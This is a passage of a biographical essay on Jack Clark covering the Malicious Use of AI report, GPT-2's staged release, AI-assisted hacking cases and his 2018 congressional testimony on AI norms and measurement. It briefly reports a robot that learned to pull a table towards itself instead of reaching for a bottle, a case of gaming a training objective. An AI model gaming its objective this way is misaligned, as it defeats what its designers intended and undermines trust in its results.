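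Clark wrote that publishing everything seemed "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future", after some more progress in hardware and algorithms. The next item in the newsletter gave an example, a Baidu system that cloned a voice from a few recordings. Its best results needed a hundred samples and still sounded, he wrote, like "a troll speaking from the bottom of a well", but he expected real problems after "a few more compute turns". The report he had just recommended used voice cloning as its example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full, yet he linked to Baidu's paper without suggesting that the company should have held anything back.

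### Objections and replies

Some of the coverage was lurid. The Next Web (2018) called the report "utterly terrifying". Jon Collins, a technology analyst, made a more useful complaint on Gigaom, quoted in Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better*. He wrote that "we can all conjure disaster scenarios", but that nobody can set priorities without assessing how likely those scenarios are.

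Collins was right. Brundage and colleagues had warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and they made a few rough comparisons. For example, they thought the most destructive attacks were the least likely, because the organisations with the most to lose would get defences first. But they gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether to worry more about phishing or about their scenario of a cleaning robot with a bomb inside it. Experts have since tried to put numbers on AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported estimates that stayed above 10% even if mitigations made the harms less severe. Those figures are still judgements, but they are specific enough to debate.

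Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author from Cambridge, also answered the charge of alarmism in Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He conceded that hype about AI had outstripped fact for decades, but insisted that "the risks are real". Brundage told the same outlet, in *Artificial Intelligence Raises Real Risks from Malicious Hackers, Rogue States* (2018), that everyone involved saw many positive uses for AI, and that the report was meant to fill a gap in the literature. Filling that gap is a good reason to study misuse, though it doesn't establish how urgent the problem was.

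A critic in Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018) thought that regulating uses of AI was impossible, because nobody can foresee them and "all we have is the science fiction" of programmes like Black Mirror. He saw more promise in laws about personal data. He was objecting to the report, but Clark was similarly pessimistic about regulation.

Futurism attacked the report's ideas about openness. It argued that companies already kept many algorithms secret, that researchers struggled to reproduce published results, and that outsiders needed access to find racial and gender bias. It also argued that secrecy would not stop determined criminals and might hinder people trying to make AI safer. These drawbacks are real, but Futurism overstated the proposal by describing Brundage and colleagues as recommending secrecy. They had asked whether to withhold some findings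 and had stressed the benefits of openness. Futurism also thought that researchers should hesitate before making everything open by default, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much to withhold.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried out the report's proposals in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned from about eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. Clark signed the announcement, as did Brundage, who had joined OpenAI. OpenAI had said in its Charter ten months earlier that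 it expected to publish less.

Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while outside partners studied the risks. Later in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

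OpenAI released the full model in November, by which time withholding it was doing little to protect the public. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that its detection software could identify the model's text about 95% of the time. Cornell researchers had found that people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version half its size.

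The experiment couldn't show whether the caution had been necessary. The lack of misuse might mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The experiment did show how short a delay could be, since two people with modest funding ended OpenAI's monopoly in about six months. Still, GPT-2 was a sensible model to practise on, because a laboratory that waits for an obviously dangerous model before it tries holding one back will have to learn how under much worse conditions.

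In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 private and offered access to it over the internet, much as the report had suggested. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size. It openly cited competition as well as safety, but outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason counted, a problem Brundage and colleagues had worried about. Clark's prediction that full openness would become unacceptable has proved only partly true. The leading American laboratories stopped releasing their best models, but Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others published powerful ones for anybody to download.

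### Hacking and synthetic media since 2018

The report's forecast about phishing has held up well. In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested emails on 101 people. Messages researched and written by AI got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same rate as messages by human experts. A generic email got 12%. The sample is small, but as the report predicted, an attacker can now produce convincing messages with little effort.

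Documented hacking with AI came later. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company Clark co-founded, reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, though Claude's results sometimes included invalid passwords. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, but these disclosures were unflattering.

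Both cases fit the prediction that AI would let fewer people attack more targets. They came after the report's five-year horizon ended in February 2023, but the report had called such attacks only plausible within that time. Defenders also gained from AI. In 2016, the winning program in a hacking contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did badly against human experts. In the final of DARPA's 2025 contest, the competing AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers planted, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

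Voice cloning improved about as much as Clark had expected. In a 2025 study by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged cloned voices to be human 58% of the time and genuine recordings 62% of the time. That July, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in voice and text messages to foreign ministers. The report also suggested that software might one day impersonate people in video calls. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

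The political forecasts are harder to judge. In 2016, Clark had imagined a forged declaration of war, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that fakes could damage public debate. The clearest harms so far have been fraud and sexual deepfakes of real people, which the report mentions only briefly. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 US presidential election, but cautioned that they had too little data to rule it out.

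## Testimony to Congress and the move to policy director, 2018

On 18 April 2018, two months after the Malicious Use report came out, Clark made its argument in testimony to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology. He asked for shared ethical norms among AI developers, more money for education, and a government effort to measure AI.

### The hearing

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat. This was the last of three hearings. The members had heard from companies and academics in February and from government agencies in March. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), covers about an hour and a half. The committee wrote in its notice for the hearing that the series centered on what role the government should play in AI.

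Clark testified with three other witnesses. Gary Shapiro ran the Consumer Technology Association, which represents 2,200 American companies, and wanted "light touch regulation". Terah Lyons ran the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies had founded with academic and civil-society groups. Ben Buchanan studied cybersecurity at Harvard. Members asked a lot about privacy because Mark Zuckerberg had testified the week before about Cambridge Analytica, a political firm that had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users.

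### Norms first, laws later

Clark (2018) argued in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that researchers, companies and policymakers should work out ethical norms together. As in his newsletter, he doubted that traditional controls could work on software that runs on ordinary computers. He wanted developers to think carefully before releasing anything that others could easily use to cause harm, and to examine their own work as an attacker would. He said the government could bring the right people together and adopt the norms in its own use of AI. He offered to help run a workshop in Washington on malicious uses of AI.

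Clark was more moderate before Congress than in the newsletter, where he had called regulating AI mostly a "non-starter". He said that agreed conventions could become "templates for law" and would make it easier to regulate AI's consequences later. He also hoped that norms would let the country avoid "reactive regulation", so he left open how much law he expected.

His main example of the danger was deepfakes. He described a demonstration at MIT that mapped Donald Trump's face onto Barack Obama's and the reverse, citing his own tweet of 1 March 2018, which included a video of face mapping. The video is reasonable evidence that the technique worked in a demonstration, but it can't show how much skill or time a propagandist would need, which Congress had to know.

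Clark also wrote that there was "no indication anyone was harmed" as a direct result of deepfakes. This was wrong, because people had already put women's faces into pornography without their consent. Later that month, a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread widely online as part of a campaign to silence her.

### Do norms work?

Clark answered that "we know that it works" and gave bias in AI systems as an example. Researchers had shown that AI systems treated some groups worse than others, and he wrote that companies had usually responded with "substantive tweaks", without any need for hard laws.

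The best test of this came out after he testified. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published error rates for software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three companies' software did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies again later that year, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested Amazon's software, which the first study had not covered, and it misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

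So Clark was partly right, because public criticism got three companies to improve their products quickly. But Amazon, which sold a similar product, had not fixed the same problem, which suggests that the three were responding to embarrassment more than to an industry-wide norm. Buolamwini said at a later House Science Committee hearing, where Clark also testified, that an Amazon vice president had made false statements to discredit her research (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

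Some of the tweaks were also less substantive than Clark implied. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled a picture of Black people as gorillas. Wired reported in January 2018 that Google had dealt with this by stopping the software from labelling anything a gorilla.

The evidence from bias is even weaker for misuse, where Clark most wanted norms, because the anonymous Reddit user who made the first deepfakes, unlike IBM and Microsoft, had no customers or reputation to protect.

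Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued for binding rules at the 2019 hearing. She called companies' ethical principles "a positive start" but said there were no examples of public enforcement behind them. She wanted Congress to require companies and agencies to assess a system's likely effects before using it, to tell the public when AI helps make decisions about consumers, and to protect whistleblowers. She also wanted technology companies to waive trade secrecy where it blocks outside audits. Clark's argument depended on outsiders finding problems, which they can do only in systems they can test.

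Clark objected that AI moves too fast for existing regulatory tools. That is a good reason not to write technical details into law, but it hardly applies to Whittaker's proposals, which would work much the same whatever the technology. In 2018 Shapiro, the industry's representative, had told Hurd's subcommittee that fear of government action "does drive industry to act". If he was right, voluntary norms work best when companies expect a law to follow.

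### PhD places and jobs

Clark's second proposal was to pay for more PhD students in AI, including students from abroad. He wrote that companies were hiring academics away and recruiting students earlier, while universities lacked the money to keep up with demand. He wanted the government to fund PhD places directly rather than through larger research grants, which would mean more paperwork for professors.

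In a footnote, Clark gave figures for the University of California at Berkeley. In 2011 it received 474 applications for AI PhDs and admitted 13 people, or 2.7%. In 2018 it received 2,229 and admitted 46, or 2.1%. Clark was right that demand had grown faster than places, since applications rose 4.7-fold and places 3.5-fold. But Berkeley already rejected 97% of applicants in 2011, and it would have needed only 15 more places in 2018 to admit the same proportion. Part of the rise in applications could also come from each applicant applying to more universities. Clark gave no source for the numbers, and figures from one famous department are weak evidence about the whole country.

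He also wanted public money to help universities turn research into startups, which would draw still more people out of academia. He had admitted in his newsletter in 2016 that OpenAI was guilty of hiring academics away, but he did not repeat this to Congress.

Clark slightly misstated a statistic from the AI Index, which he helped run. He wrote that Indeed listed 4.5 times as many US jobs requiring AI skills as in 2013, but the Index had reported that the *share* of jobs requiring those skills had grown 4.5-fold. If Indeed's total listings also grew, the number of AI jobs rose by more than Clark said.

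The bigger problem is that neither version shows how rare these jobs were. *AI-related job postings as share of all postings*, a table from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, shows the estimated share rising from 0.022% in January 2013 to 0.101% in November 2017, or from about one posting in 4,500 to one in 1,000. The institute's accompanying post, *How big is AI-related employment?*, called the Index's presentation "extremely misleading hype". This is harsh, since the growth was real, but a member of Congress who heard only "4.5 times" would probably have imagined a much larger workforce.

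Clark also asked for more retraining, and cited three forecasts of how automation would affect jobs worldwide. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs and create 2 million by 2020. For the same year, the research firm Gartner expected 1.8 million lost and 2.3 million created. The consultancy McKinsey expected between 400 and 800 million lost by 2030, and between 555 and 890 million created. He concluded that these "divergent estimates" made it clear that AI would cause significant disruption. But estimates this far apart show that nobody knew how much disruption AI would cause. Gartner's figures, for instance, would be a tiny change in a world with more than three billion workers.

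Clark was more careful when Kelly asked how to help people who lose their jobs. He said he had no good economic model of how a new industrial robot affects a manufacturing region, and that without one the government couldn't know where to spend on retraining. But economists had already begun to build such models. In 2017, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

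### Measuring AI

Clark's third proposal grew out of his work on the AI Index. He listed what the Index team could not find out. Companies kept the performance of self-driving cars secret, and robotics had no standard testing environments. There was little information on where governments and companies were using AI, and little coordinated study of whether AI was ready for uses such as health care.

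Clark wanted long-term public funding to fill these gaps, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might lead the work. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. He argued that officials who measured AI themselves would understand it better and depend less on witnesses like him. He told the subcommittee that measurement could be "a kind of early warning system" that would allow regulation "before harm occurs".

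This was his strongest proposal. It would be useful whether AI turned out to be dangerous or overhyped, and people who disagreed about regulation could all support it. Buchanan wanted to measure how companies protect personal data, and Shapiro liked the idea too. Its weakness is that a warning helps only if somebody has the power to act on it, and Clark did not say who that would be.

He also wanted government agencies to hold more competitions, like the DARPA contests that had helped start the self-driving car industry. Route Fifty focused its report of the hearing on this idea. Hurd asked how Clark would judge a contest to find overpayments in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Clark said designers must choose an AI system's goal carefully because the system is built to pursue whatever goal they set. He suggested scoring entries by how quickly people get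 through the system, and said he couldn't think of "anything too bad" that would happen.

A program could win that contest by rejecting every claim immediately, and speed has little to do with overpayments. Clark had made the mistake he had just described, though he was improvising and did advise Hurd to study any goal before setting it.

### Where the witnesses differed

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pointed out that the United States restricts exports of satellite and nuclear technology and asked Clark whether it should do the same with AI. Clark replied that AI "runs on consumer hardware" and uses mathematics that people learn in high school, so export and arms controls "do not really apply here". FedScoop's *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI’s ethical challenges* reported his answer as an argument that controls would be futile.

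Clark was right that no government can stop people from learning an algorithm, but he overlooked the hardware when he told Issa that there was no specific thing to control. A month later, OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Training on that scale takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments can control their sale. In October 2022, the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

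Hurd asked whether the first rule of ethical AI should be that people can find out how a system reached its decision. Buchanan thought explanations were vital in general but could imagine doing without them in medicine if a program diagnosed cancer very well. Clark proposed that decisions should be "sensible". He said that we trust disaster workers to improvise because we trust their training, even if they can't fully explain what they did, and that we could treat AI the same way.

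The analogy is weak because people who go through the same training already share much common sense. Clark himself soon gave a good counterexample. When Hurd asked about using algorithms to predict who will commit crimes, Clark described an OpenAI robot that researchers had trained to reach for a water bottle, but which learned to pull the table towards itself. He warned that a system judging people might be making "completely bananas decisions" with no easy way to find out. Shapiro was comfortable with such predictions in airport security but less so in decisions about releasing prisoners. Buchanan pointed out that courts were already using secret commercial software in sentencing.

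The main disagreement on privacy was between Shapiro and Buchanan. Shapiro attacked Europe's new data protection law and said that customers knowingly trade information for free services. Buchanan said that an organisation that cannot protect data should not collect it. Issa then proposed safe harbours, which would limit a company's legal liability if it followed agreed practices. Shapiro welcomed the idea, but Buchanan feared that Congress would lock in practices that were far from adequate. Clark did not comment on safe harbours, though they are one way to turn norms into law.

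### The OpenAI Charter

Clark ended his written testimony with the full text of the OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI had published nine days earlier. He presented it as an example of another norm he wanted, that companies publicly commit to standards that fit the importance of AI.

The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use its influence for everyone's benefit, to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to encourage other developers to adopt it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it, typically when the project had a better-than-even chance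 of success within two years. OpenAI also said it published most of its research but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

In June 2018, Brockman told another House hearing, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI safe, so any project should leave enough time to get it right. He added that a more adversarial climate would likely lead to a worse outcome. Clark had presented his proposals to Congress mainly as ways for the United States to stay ahead. The two positions are compatible if the leading country uses its lead to slow down, but neither man explained how it would do that.

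The Charter has a similar tension. OpenAI said it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence, but every laboratory that reasons this way speeds up the race. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to AGI to deserve help. It has never announced that a rival met this test, although Clark and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, a competitor devoted to safety. OpenAI has most clearly kept its promise to publish less.

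Nobody discussed the Charter at the hearing. When Hurd asked about the next technical milestone, Lyons named more general AI and guessed that it was "probably decades" away. Hurd did not ask Clark, whose employer, OpenAI, was trying to build it.

### From communications to policy

Clark had been doing policy work for some time. In 2017 he took part in a study of AI by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress and advises it. The study, published in March 2018, covered cybersecurity, self-driving cars, criminal justice and financial services. He had also joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and given the opening keynote at a Princeton conference on AI and ethics.

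Clark was still strategy and communications director when he testified in April 2018. He was introduced as policy director in 80,000 Hours' interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, released in March 2019, so he changed roles at some point between the two. OpenAI was taking policy more seriously in that period, and Brockman told Congress in June 2018 that policy was one of the organisation's three main arms, along with capabilities and safety.

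In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) gave the House Science Committee a sharper version of his 2018 proposals. He asked for "a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI, and for the government to keep testing AI products for bias, perhaps through NIST. He also wanted federal agencies to disclose which AI systems they bought. He had become more interested in who is harmed when AI fails, and wrote that whenever people call a system "good enough", we should ask whom it is good enough for.

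In a footnote, Clark explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products and had no business that regulation could hurt. It was not yet selling products, but it had set up a profit-making company three months earlier to attract investors, and it began selling access to its models the following year.

### What the government took up

Hurd and Kelly (2018) published the subcommittee's conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* that September. They wanted more federal research spending, partly to support graduate students, and a national AI competition modelled on DARPA's. They wrote that a widely agreed way of measuring AI's safety should come before any new regulation, and that NIST was well placed to help develop it. They cited the AI Index and the Malicious Use report.

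NIST did become central to the government's work on AI. In February 2019 the Trump administration told it to plan technical standards for AI. That December, NIST published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, many of which falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The tests were very close to what Clark had requested in June 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute within NIST, which later agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The second Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept the testing.

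Clark may have helped, but much of this could have happened without him. NIST had been testing face recognition since about 2000, and a 2016 White House plan had already called for AI benchmarks. Clark also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for it in 2019, but Congress left the money out of the final budget, and the GAO expanded its own technology team instead.

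### Clark's later views on regulation

AI for Good's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* lists Clark as head of public benefit at Anthropic. He has changed his mind about some kinds of control. In June 2025 he urged a House committee on competition with China to strengthen export controls on advanced chips. In September 2025 he publicly backed California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, though he said he would still prefer a federal standard.

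The change is smaller than it looks. SB 53 requires companies to disclose information, which Clark had wanted since his work on the AI Index, and it turns voluntary practices into legal duties, much as he had predicted in 2018. He did reverse his position on exports, with good reason, because the most capable systems no longer ran on anything like consumer hardware.

His employer's interests had also changed. Relying on norms suited OpenAI in 2018. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it over smaller companies. SB 53 is weak evidence for this, because its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that includes Anthropic and exempts most startups.
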